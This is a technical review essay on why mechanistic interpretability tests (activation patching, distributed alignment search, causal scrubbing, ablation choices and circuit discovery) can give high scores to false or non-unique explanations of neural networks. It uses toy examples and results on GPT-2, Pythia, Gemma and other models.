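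In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the Jacobian of layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with that of a transcoder trained to replace it. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match up to scale. Nearly all of it came from features that copy single neurons, which reached the same 0.3 on their own. All the other features together reached only about 0.05.

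Some of the mismatch behind the 0.3 probably comes from using so few units, so the figure doesn't prove that the transcoder uses a different mechanism. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried keeping only the most active neurons of the original layer, which are part of the real mechanism. In late layers, the Jacobian of these neurons matched the full layer's about as well as the transcoder's did, or better. The 0.05 is more worrying, because the features that don't copy neurons include some of the easiest to interpret. For about three quarters of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found a transcoder feature that responded to the phrase, but they found almost no neurons that did. They are unsure how far, if at all, the original model represents these features.

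## Interventions that produce the right output by a route the model does not use

A hypothesis can also pass because the test changes how the network works. Replacing part of an activation may create a combination of values that no input produces, and the network may then reach the expected output by a route it doesn't normally use.

### How patching can open a new route

Networks often seem to spread a feature over many neurons, so researchers sometimes patch a direction instead of a whole component. They measure how far the activation extends along that direction, replace that number with its value on another input, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

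Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead, using a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number *x* and has three hidden units with the values (*x*, 0, *x*). Its output is

0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit = *x*

The first unit copies the input but has no effect on the output, so it is called *causally disconnected*. The second unit is called *dormant* because it is always zero but would change the output if it weren't. Only the third unit carries the input to the output.

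Suppose the network is running on the input 1, with hidden values (1, 0, 1), and we patch it along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the hidden values from the input 5, which are (5, 0, 5). The first two values add up to 1 on the input 1 and 5 on the input 5, so the patch raises their sum by 4. The direction weights them equally, so each goes up by 2. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

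The same thing happens for any two inputs. Patching from *x*′ into *x* gives the hidden values ((*x* + *x*′)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, *x*). The output becomes *x*′, although the third unit still holds *x*.

| What we patch, from input 5 into input 1 | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units, each in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
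| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

This is enough to give a false hypothesis a perfect causal scrubbing score. Redwood Research's method can test a claim about a direction by splitting an activation into the part along that direction and the remainder. Suppose the hypothesis is that the direction (1, 1, 0) carries the input and the remainder is irrelevant. If the reference input is 5 and the algorithm takes the remainder from the input 1, the hidden values are again (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5. The output always equals the reference input, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. The true hypothesis, that the third unit carries the input, also recovers 100%.

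### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence, and the name movers use this signal to attend to the other name. They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to find a direction that carries the signal. DAS adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, so a successful patch would make the model choose the wrong name.

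They searched the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task. They also searched the *residual stream* after layer 8, which is the running total of all the components' outputs up to that point. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's margin for the right name. A reduction of 100% brings the margin to zero, and a larger one makes the model favour the wrong name on average.

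| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so changes along at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect downstream. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the margin, but patching a single direction inside it cut the margin by nearly half. Most of that cut disappeared when the team removed the part of the direction that has no effect by itself, as in the toy network. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect when the team removed its disconnected part, which they defined as whatever the name movers' queries can't read.

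The team tested the direction on new names, objects and templates, so the MLP result wasn't overfitting to particular sentences. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore very weak evidence that training gave the layer a role in the task.

The team got a similar result for facts in the larger model GPT-2 XL. Patching along one direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect vanished when they removed the direction's disconnected part. They connect this with ROME, a method that rewrites a fact with a small change to one MLP's output weights. In layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits closely resembled interventions on a single direction. This could explain an earlier finding by Hase and colleagues that such edits succeed even in layers that don't appear to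 store the fact. An edit can succeed by creating a new route to the output, so its success doesn't show where the model stored the fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that interpretability methods should be able to discover them.

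One of their objections is that removing the disconnected part can also make the right direction look wrong. In the toy network, the right direction is (0, 0, 1), the third unit. Lowering the second unit by 1 and raising the third by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so part of (0, 0, 1) is disconnected. Removing that part leaves the shorter vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with it moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

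This figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues rescale such vectors to length 1, which moves the output the full distance to 5. Rescaling thus reduces the loss of effect, although Wu and colleagues expected it to increase the loss. Wu and colleagues' objection still holds, because the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) does at least as well, keeping 100% of its effect with rescaling and 40% without. The test therefore can't identify the right direction in the toy network, whose output is a single number. It may work better in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs and different directions can leave quite different remainders.

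Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP direction has much effect on the model's answer. Patching along it changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, against 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. They got similar figures in their own experiments, 4% and 70%, and read the 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the margin can shrink by a large percentage even when the change in probability is trivial. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the margin halves but the answer stays the same.

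Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to the same signal, so three components with an effect of this size would reliably change the answer. The model's margin also averages about 3.5, so a cut of nearly half is usually much larger than in the example with 0.505. Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about the experiment on facts. Each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so the experiment shows only that some direction can force one particular answer.

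The two sides agree on the measurements but disagree about what they mean. In the toy network, patching from 5 into 1 along (1, −1, 0) moves the output to −3, which is as far as (1, 1, 0) moves it, but in the opposite direction. The network could therefore be described as having two extra routes that always cancel. Wu and colleagues compare this to computing *x* as *x* − *x* + *x*. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible, and that a change of coordinates would make the misleading direction look like the real one. But they think the description is unlikely to be right for language models. Their argument implies that almost any MLP between two communicating components will contain such a direction, whatever its weights, and it would be surprising if all of these layers were really involved.

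This seems right for someone who wants to explain what GPT-2 does on its own inputs, since replacing the MLP's whole activation barely affects the answer. The extra routes matter more to someone who plans to edit the model, because an edit could activate them.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of patching a learned direction with that of patching the whole activation at the same place. In the layer 8 MLP, the direction's effect is 46.7% and the whole activation's is −8%. A larger effect from the direction is a useful warning but doesn't prove that the route is false, because the residual-stream direction also has a larger effect than the whole activation. Checking for unnatural activations isn't decisive either. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention produce activations outside the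 network's natural range. Even patching the toy network's third unit, the correct one, produces (1, 0, 5), a combination that no input gives.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS can also match a network to an algorithm with named steps. Suppose the network sees two pairs of items and should answer "true" if both pairs are equal or neither is, and "false" otherwise. The hypothesis is that it first computes whether the first pair is equal. On the items A, A, B, C, only the first pair is equal, so the answer is "false". On D, E, F, F, the first pair is unequal. If we insert that value into the algorithm's run on A, A, B, C, neither pair counts as equal and the answer becomes "true". Researchers make the corresponding swap in the network and check whether it also answers "true". The percentage of swaps on which the network and algorithm agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*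 (IIA).

To make the swap, researchers need to know which part of the activation represents the truth value. An *alignment map* converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers of the same length and can convert them back. Researchers assign some of these numbers to the truth value, swap those numbers, and convert the result back into activations. They train the map so that the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's. DAS normally uses a linear map that only rotates the activations.

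Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
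- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. The second almost always holds for randomly initialised transformers if we ignore rounding, and the third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice. Roughly, the proof works because each activation identifies the input that produced it. A sufficiently complex map can therefore compute the values of the algorithm's variables, even if the network never does. After the swap, the map can convert the new values into whatever activation makes the rest of the network give the required answer, so the map performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

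The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so the team also tried to train some, using a small three-layer network on the task with four items. With linear maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest where the network stores the truth values. That evidence disappeared when the team used non-linear maps, because IIA was then close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights, which had not learned the task.

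They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the indirect-object task. The algorithm first determined the order of the names and then chose one. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and almost perfectly with randomly initialised ones. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA from the start of training. Near-perfect IIA with such a flexible map is therefore not evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

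The attempt failed for one algorithm for the four-item task, which copied the first item and then computed the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, and the team thinks their maps were too small for it. On the indirect-object task, maps trained on one set of names also failed on sentences with different names. That suggests testing maps on new names, though the misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 passed such a test.

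An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, though this assumes that networks represent features linearly. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only after full training, and their IIA roughly followed the model's own performance. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites a small recurrent network with clearly non-linear representations, but reports no known pretrained large language model in which a non-linear representation had been shown to play such a causal role. A linear map may miss a non-linear feature, while a more flexible map may seem to find one that the model does not use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks.

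Linear maps can also produce false matches. The misleading direction in the toy network is linear, and *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps more flexible than rotations connect causally unrelated features. In one of its tests, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Restricting the map makes a false match harder to find, but a high IIA does not by itself show that the network uses the same route without the intervention.

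### When the type of ablation decides the result

Even without a fitted map, the choice of replacement values can determine whether a component seems to matter. Redwood gives the example of a network that falls back on module M3 when M2 is off, because it was trained with dropout. To make this more precise, suppose that M2 and M3 both represent the correct answer as +1 or −1, each equally common, and that the network ignores M3 unless M2 is exactly 0.

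The network still gets every answer right when M2 is zero-ablated. Mean ablation has the same effect, because the mean of M2 is zero. Resampling gives M2 the wrong value half the time, and accuracy falls to 50%. A hypothesis that omits M2 therefore looks perfect under zero or mean ablation and useless under resampling.

Zero ablation shows that the network can work without M2, which matters to someone who wants to remove it. It doesn't show whether the network uses M2 in normal operation, but resampling shows that it does.

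The disagreement can also go the other way. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the language model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as Paris and Stockholm. For each question, he selected 12 MLP neurons from layers 14 and 21, mainly for how much the margin fell when he set them to zero. He then replaced their activations at the last token of the prompt in several ways:

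| Replacement for the 12 neurons' activations | Median fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
| Their average over other capital questions | 0% |
| Their values on a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Their values on a question with the other correct letter | −1% |

Zero ablation makes these neurons look important to the answer. Setting 12 random neurons from the same layers to zero had almost no effect, so the selected group would pass the usual comparison with chance. Zeroing the selected neurons also affected rephrased questions and ten new questions, where the margin fell by 24%. One neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on every question, even when Yavuz swapped the order of the options.

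But the neurons' activations barely changed between questions. They typically had a magnitude of about 2.5 and differed from their average by only about 0.12. Setting them to zero removed a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, while resampling replaced it with an almost identical one. If a hypothesis leaves out these neurons, about 73% of the margin remains under zero ablation and practically all of it remains under resampling.

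The 27% is good evidence that the model needs these neurons near their usual values to keep its full margin, but not that they store or retrieve the capital of France. The resampling result counts against that interpretation, because values from a question about another country worked equally well. But all the replacement values came from capital questions in the same two-option format, so the neurons could still carry useful information that these questions share, such as the format. Values from a different kind of question might have lowered the margin.

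This preprint has a single author, and its first study tested one model with 0.6 billion parameters on 20 questions. That study used only one random group of neurons per question and didn't intervene at earlier positions in the prompt. In Yavuz's second study, on questions that require two facts, resampling some of the selected neurons did about as much damage as setting them to zero, so the two ablations don't always disagree.

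## Incompatible hypotheses with equal scores

A high score is also weak evidence for a hypothesis if a rival that contradicts it scores just as high. Anyone who concludes from a high score that a hypothesis is right is assuming that no such rival exists.

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data can determine it uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, extended the term to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the field's statistical foundations, gives a formal version. Each explanation *e* has to answer questions about the network, such as what it would output if we forced a component to 1. The explanation's error is

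L(*e*) = average over the questions of D(the network's answer, *e*'s answer)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error, ignoring differences that researchers have agreed not to count. Identifiability therefore depends on the questions and the candidates as well as on the network.

Two different explanations don't always conflict. "The network sorts the list" and "the network sorts each half and merges them" can both be true, because the second only adds detail. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The location criterion is debatable, because if a network keeps two copies of a value, "the value is here" and "the value is there"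 contradict each other only if each is meant as a complete account.

### Two copies of one input

The smallest example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is a network with two such copies. The input *X* is 0 or 1, components A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. The output therefore always equals *X*, and either copy alone is enough to produce it. The table compares four possible circuits with the full network. Each circuit is run with the components outside it set to 0, and it implies that forcing any of those components to 1 will not change the output.

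| Circuit | Output | Prediction if A is forced to 1 | Prediction if B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | *X* | 1 | *X* |
| B | *X* | *X* | 1 |
| A and B | *X* | 1 | 1 |
| Full network | *X* | 1 | 1 |

Three of the circuits have perfect faithfulness. Preferring small circuits makes things worse, because it eliminates the only complete circuit and leaves A and B tied. No other preference that treats A and B the same can break this tie, since swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

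Forcing single components to 1 separates the circuits. If we force A to 1, the network outputs 1 on every input, but the circuit with only B predicts 0 when *X* is 0. If we instead force A to 0, the output doesn't change because B still supplies the answer, so ablating one component at a time this way would make both A and B look irrelevant.

Resampling also breaks the tie. Suppose both inputs are equally common and the hypothesis is that only B matters. When *X* is 0, A receives a 1 half of the time and the output is wrong. A quarter of all runs are therefore wrong, compared with half when the labels are shuffled. If every error adds the same amount to the loss, this hypothesis recovers only 50% of the loss, while the complete hypothesis recovers 100%.

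This example is easy to resolve because we know where the copies are. In a larger network, two routes may be interchangeable on some inputs and not on others. The paper describes finding interventions that separate them as an open problem. Still, if an explanation is correct on every question, adding questions can reduce the number of explanations tied with it but cannot increase it.

### Counting the explanations of an XOR network

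Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively so they could count how many explanations get equal scores. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes the XOR of two bits. They searched it in two directions.

In one search, researchers first ran every possible subset of the network's neurons and connections on its own and found 85 circuits that got every answer right. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. They chose a cut point that divides the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s, and checked whether a gate could produce those values from the 0s and 1s of the neurons feeding into it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total.

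In the other search, they started with two algorithms, both formulas for XOR, and looked for neurons that carried the formulas' intermediate values. Both formulas had perfect interchange intervention accuracy when they swapped these neurons' activations between inputs. There were 159 ways to place the formulas in the network.

Many of the explanations counted in these totals differ very little. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit with their cut points. In half of them, one first-layer neuron is NAND (1 unless both bits are 1) and another is NOR (1 only if both bits are 0). NAND is never 0 while NOR is 1, and that is the only case in which "NAND or NOR" would differ from NAND alone. A later neuron can therefore be read as either. The 24 readings form six groups when sorted by cut points, and readings within a group give every neuron the same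 value on every input.

The other half of the list swaps the labels of the two first-layer neurons. Both versions work because each neuron's activation falls as the number of ones in the input rises from zero to two. A cut between one and two ones makes the neuron NAND, and a cut between zero and one makes it NOR, so both labels are true of both neurons. The labels seem to conflict because a logic gate has only two values, but the description "both neurons count the ones" would cover both readings.

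The 45,543 readings therefore probably include far fewer real conflicts than their number suggests. The 85 circuits may also overlap heavily, since adding an idle connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit. However, the search missed any explanation in which several neurons together represent one gate.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of algorithm placements from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation, and the circuit search covered only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

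Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Some of the ambiguity may therefore come from spare capacity, because a network with an easy task can do it in several places. Large language models have much harder tasks but also far more capacity, so it's unclear whether they would have more or fewer explanations than these small networks.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s in the MNIST dataset. It was too large to search in full, so they searched only the last few layers, which were three neurons wide, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each can be combined with the intact earlier layers, which count as a valid circuit by the paper's definition, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits. The ambiguity can therefore persist in a network trained on real images, but the part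 they searched was tiny, and nobody has counted the circuits in the rest.

### Separate groups of neurons that flip the same answer

Although nobody can list every explanation of a language model, researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons. Yavuz did this in his second study, using questions that require two facts. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz took the activations of 12 selected neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and patched them into the full question at its last token. The model then answered "Simba".

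He repeated this with up to 11 questions in each of three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Random groups of 12 never flipped an answer.

| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Of these, questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each flip the answer | Size of the smallest flipping subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 1 to 6 neurons |
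| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 1 to 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 1 to 7 neurons |

A researcher who found one of these subsets might claim that the model stores the intermediate fact there, while a colleague could make the same claim about a subset with no neurons in common.

But two separate subsets can be parts of one mechanism. Suppose the model's margin for the right answer is 3 and each patched neuron lowers it by 1. Patching any four of the 12 neurons then brings the margin to −1 and flips the answer. The group therefore divides into three separate sets of four that all pass the test, even though all 12 neurons contribute equally to the same result.

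Yavuz's data look much like this. Adding up the effects of single neurons explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, depending on the model. Separate flipping subsets were also more common when the model had a small margin, which takes fewer neurons to flip. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4 and 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, so this comparison is only suggestive.

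The experiment also doesn't establish what the neurons represent. Patching them with activations from an unrelated two-fact question typically lowered the margin by about 85% to 92%, so much of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer rather than inserting "Simba". Yavuz identified the separate subsets by their margins and didn't check what the model would write.

### Early layers or late layers

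Different choices of method can also lead to different conclusions about a whole circuit. Mahale (2026) studied this in *Explanation Multiplicity* because European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. Such documentation is of little use if a second analyst with the same model and software would reach a different conclusion.

Mahale ran automatic circuit discovery on GPT-2 small for the indirect-object task, using 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software. The settings included the type of ablation, the performance metric, the replacement prompts and the rule for deciding how large a circuit should be. In 8,279 cases, no circuit met the chosen standard. In each of the other 7,561, a fixed program turned the circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how widely the circuit is spread.

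The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, was that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers and is widely distributed. The next, from 28%, was that it depends on a few components in late layers. The table shows how often two randomly chosen analyses disagreed:

| Comparison | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Layers and spread | 73% |
| Layers and spread, with the same performance metric | 59% |
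| Layers only | 57% |
| Layers only, with circuits of the same size | 27% |

Most of the conflict between the two leading statements, which Mahale regards as contradictory, comes from circuit size. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 connections led to a single statement, and the counts imply that it was the one about early layers. These circuits account for 87% of the analyses that produced that statement. A circuit with thousands of connections and a circuit with ten can have different dominant layers even if the large one contains the small one. Wang and colleagues' circuit for this task also has heads in both early and late layers. The 27% is better evidence of a real conflict because the circuits compared are the same size.

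*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers a more reassuring interpretation, that discovery methods pick different connections from the same underlying mechanism. The models had to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of a sequence. The researchers built the sequences from rare words, common words or a mixture, and ran the same discovery method three times for each of five conditions in five Pythia models.

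The 75 circuits looked quite different from one another. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections recurred in all three runs of the same condition. Even so, a circuit from one run was about as accurate on another run's data as on its own. Connections that the method selected for only one condition helped with the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as with their own. In all but the smallest model, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions accounted for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

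The team also checked that its tests could detect two mechanisms when they exist. It trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. In those six, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

Mahale's answer is that the GPT-2 circuits are not interchangeable in this way. Two circuits agreed on 60% of examples, in the sense that both were right or both were wrong. But circuits that are often right will agree fairly often by chance, and *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

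κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This agreement measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For Mahale's circuits it was 0.015, so knowing which examples one circuit got right was almost no help in predicting which ones another would get right.

The same correction weakens one piece of evidence in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. In all but the smallest model, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. The circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy on their own condition, and two circuits with unrelated errors at those accuracies would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples. This rough calculation from averages suggests that the agreement reflects high accuracy more than shared errors. The transfer between conditions and the two-rule experiment are better evidence for the paper's conclusion.

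The low kappa doesn't show that Mahale's circuits use different mechanisms, either. About a third of them have only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were correct about 51% of the time. These smallest circuits hardly explain the behaviour, so even when they disagree, they aren't rival hypotheses with equally high scores. The analyses also used different replacement values for everything outside the circuit, which could cause errors on different examples even if the circuit stayed the same.

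The two papers are compatible, since one kept the method fixed and varied the inputs, while the other varied the method. Both give good reason not to treat the circuit found in a single run as the model's only one. Mahale's results cover one model and one task, and a planned replication on a Pythia model had not been run when the paper appeared.

### The dispute over group multiplication

Researchers working by hand have also proposed different algorithms for the same kind of network. The network's task is to multiply two elements of a *group*, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. It receives two rearrangements, *a* and *b*, and must output their product *ab*, the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing *b* and then *a*.

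Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that networks do this with matrices. Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement *a* as a matrix ρ(*a*), so that multiplying matrices corresponds to multiplying rearrangements. According to their account, the network computes ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) and gives each possible answer *c* the score

tr( ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*)⁻¹ )

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when *c* is *ab*. Their evidence came from the networks' weights, from logits that followed this formula, and from ablations.

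Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed a different algorithm in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They studied one-hidden-layer networks that had learned to multiply rearrangements of five or six objects, and concluded that the networks sort rearrangements into sets called *cosets*. One coset contains every rearrangement that sends object 1 to position 3. If *b* sends 1 to 3 and *a* sends 3 to 5, then *ab* sends 1 to 5. Enough facts of this kind identify *ab* without any matrix multiplication. The researchers supported their conclusion by examining the weights and testing their account of the circuit, and cited their disagreement with Chughtai and colleagues as an example of how hard it is to verify an interpretation.

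A simple case shows why both accounts can fit the same outputs. Suppose ρ(*a*) is the five-by-five table with a 1 wherever *a* sends an object to a position and a 0 everywhere else. The trace then counts the objects that *ab* and *c* send to the same position, which is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other. Suppose also that a coset algorithm gives *c* one point for each object that it sends to the same position as *ab*. Its score equals the trace for every *a*, *b* and *c*, so comparing outputs could not distinguish the two algorithms.

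The weights can be ambiguous too. Any number that depends only on where *a* sends object 1 is a weighted sum of entries in ρ(*a*), so a researcher who finds such numbers in the weights could count them as evidence for either account. The accounts differ on what the hidden layer does with these numbers, so a test has to examine that computation.

Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) re-examined networks with one hidden layer in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They found structure that neither earlier paper had described and presented their more complete account as a step towards unifying the two. They used it to prove that 45% of the networks they had trained on rearrangements of five objects were at least 95% accurate. The earlier explanations alone didn't lead to any useful guarantee.

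This only partly settles the dispute. It suggests that both earlier accounts described something real but left out too much to explain how the networks get their answers. The proof didn't reach 95% for more than half of the networks, so those networks may work differently. Other accounts may also be possible, although they would have to explain the hidden layer in similar detail.

### Explanations that predict and control equally well

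Méloux and colleagues consider the view that several explanations are acceptable if they all help people predict and control the network. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. They also find this view in the reply by the developers of distributed alignment search, who defended their method partly by arguing that its explanations are useful for prediction and manipulation.

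*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely accepts this. It argues that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose, but once researchers fix the purpose, which explanation does best is objective. If several explanations tie, researchers should report all of them. For the network with two copies, if they look only at its outputs, they should report that either copy is enough. The paper adds that people who believe a network has one true algorithm need identifiability even more, because without it they can't determine from their evidence which algorithm that is.

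The pragmatic view is convincing when explanations predict and control equally well, but a tie on one test doesn't show that they do. In the network with two copies, circuits A and B predict the output equally well. Someone who trusted the circuit with only A, and ablated it to switch off the behaviour, would find that nothing changed. They would need to know about both copies to control the network.

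Some of the XOR readings differ only on combinations of neuron values that no input can produce. These readings are equally good until someone patches the neurons. A patch may create one of those combinations, and the readings would then predict different results.

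## Tests that can reject a hypothesis despite its high score

A high score supports a hypothesis only to the extent that wrong hypotheses would seldom reach it. Bayes' rule expresses this as

odds after the score = odds before the score × P(high score if right) / P(high score if wrong)

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose a researcher gives a hypothesis a 20% chance of being right (odds of 1 to 4), and 95% of right hypotheses recover at least 90% of the loss. If only 5% of wrong hypotheses recover that much, the ratio is 19, and a score that high raises the odds to 19 to 4, or an 83% chance. If half of wrong hypotheses do, the ratio is 1.9 and the chance rises only to 32%.

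Right hypotheses nearly always score high, so the ratio depends mostly on how often wrong ones do, which researchers rarely know. Trying more hypotheses lowers the ratio. If ten wrong hypotheses each have an independent 5% chance of a high score, there is a 40% chance that at least one will score high. The ratio is then at most 2.5, instead of 19, for a researcher who keeps revising until something passes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that when several explanations fit equally well, the chance of finding a spurious one grows with the size and complexity of the set of candidates.

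A second test helps if it rejects wrong hypotheses that passed the first. In the case where the score left a 32% chance that the hypothesis was right, suppose that right hypotheses pass the second test 90% of the time. If wrong hypotheses with high scores pass it 10% of the time, passing raises the chance to 81%. If they also pass 90% of the time, the chance stays at 32%.

### Completeness

Wang and colleagues' completeness test removes a set *K* of components from both the circuit *C* and the model *M*. If *F* is the average margin, completeness requires

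|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| to be small for every set *K* of components in *C*

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so nobody checks them all. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the usual shortcut of removing components of the circuit at random.

We can apply this to the earlier network whose three components contribute +3, +2 and −2, with the false hypothesis that only the first one matters:

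| Removed | Model's margin | Margin according to the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| First component | 0 | 0 |
| Second component | 1 | 3 |
| Third component | 5 | 3 |

Completeness covers only the first two rows, so the false hypothesis passes. The separate ablations in the last two rows expose it.

The completeness test is better at rejecting a wrong circuit when the omitted components' outputs change after the named component is removed. This happens in the earlier variant where the −2 component suppresses what the first component writes. Without the first component, the model keeps a margin of 2 and the circuit has a margin of 0, so the circuit fails the test.

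The test can also miss an omission when separately drawn noise hides it. In the earlier example, the model's loss and the scrubbed loss were both 4. Resampling the named component adds 4 to each, so both rise to 8 and the test shows no disagreement.

### Adversarial additions

Redwood Research proposed testing a hypothesis by letting a critic add detail to it and checking whether the predicted score changes. Redwood credits the idea largely to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. In Redwood's examples of false hypotheses that pass, the score was too high because the hypothesis ignored correlations that would have lowered it. A critic can change the score by restoring one of those correlations.

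Redwood combines the two sides' hypotheses with an operation called *join*. The joined hypothesis permits a swap only if both hypotheses permit it. Suppose the researcher claims that a node computes whether a number is above 3, and the critic adds that it computes whether the number is even. The first claim permits replacing 5 with 8, and the second permits replacing 5 with 1. The joined hypothesis permits neither, but it does permit replacing 5 with 7.

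Redwood also describes the operation in terms of graphs. We add nodes that do nothing to the two interpretation graphs until they have the same shape, then join them so that each node holds one value from each graph. For the number 5, the joined node would hold "above 3" and "odd".

In the network with three components, the critic can add the second component, the third or both. The table shows the results if causal scrubbing draws any components that remain unimportant from the same random input:

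| Critic's addition | Average margin | Share of the model's margin | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Second component | 5 | 167% | 102% |
| Third component | 1 | 33% | 58% |
| Both | 3 | 100% | 100% |

Adding the third component alone shows that the hypothesis is wrong, whether we measure the margin or the loss. Adding the second alone clearly changes the margin but barely changes the loss, which was already close to zero. Adding both doesn't reveal the error, because the hypothesis is then complete and scores 100%. The critic therefore has to look for a partial correction.

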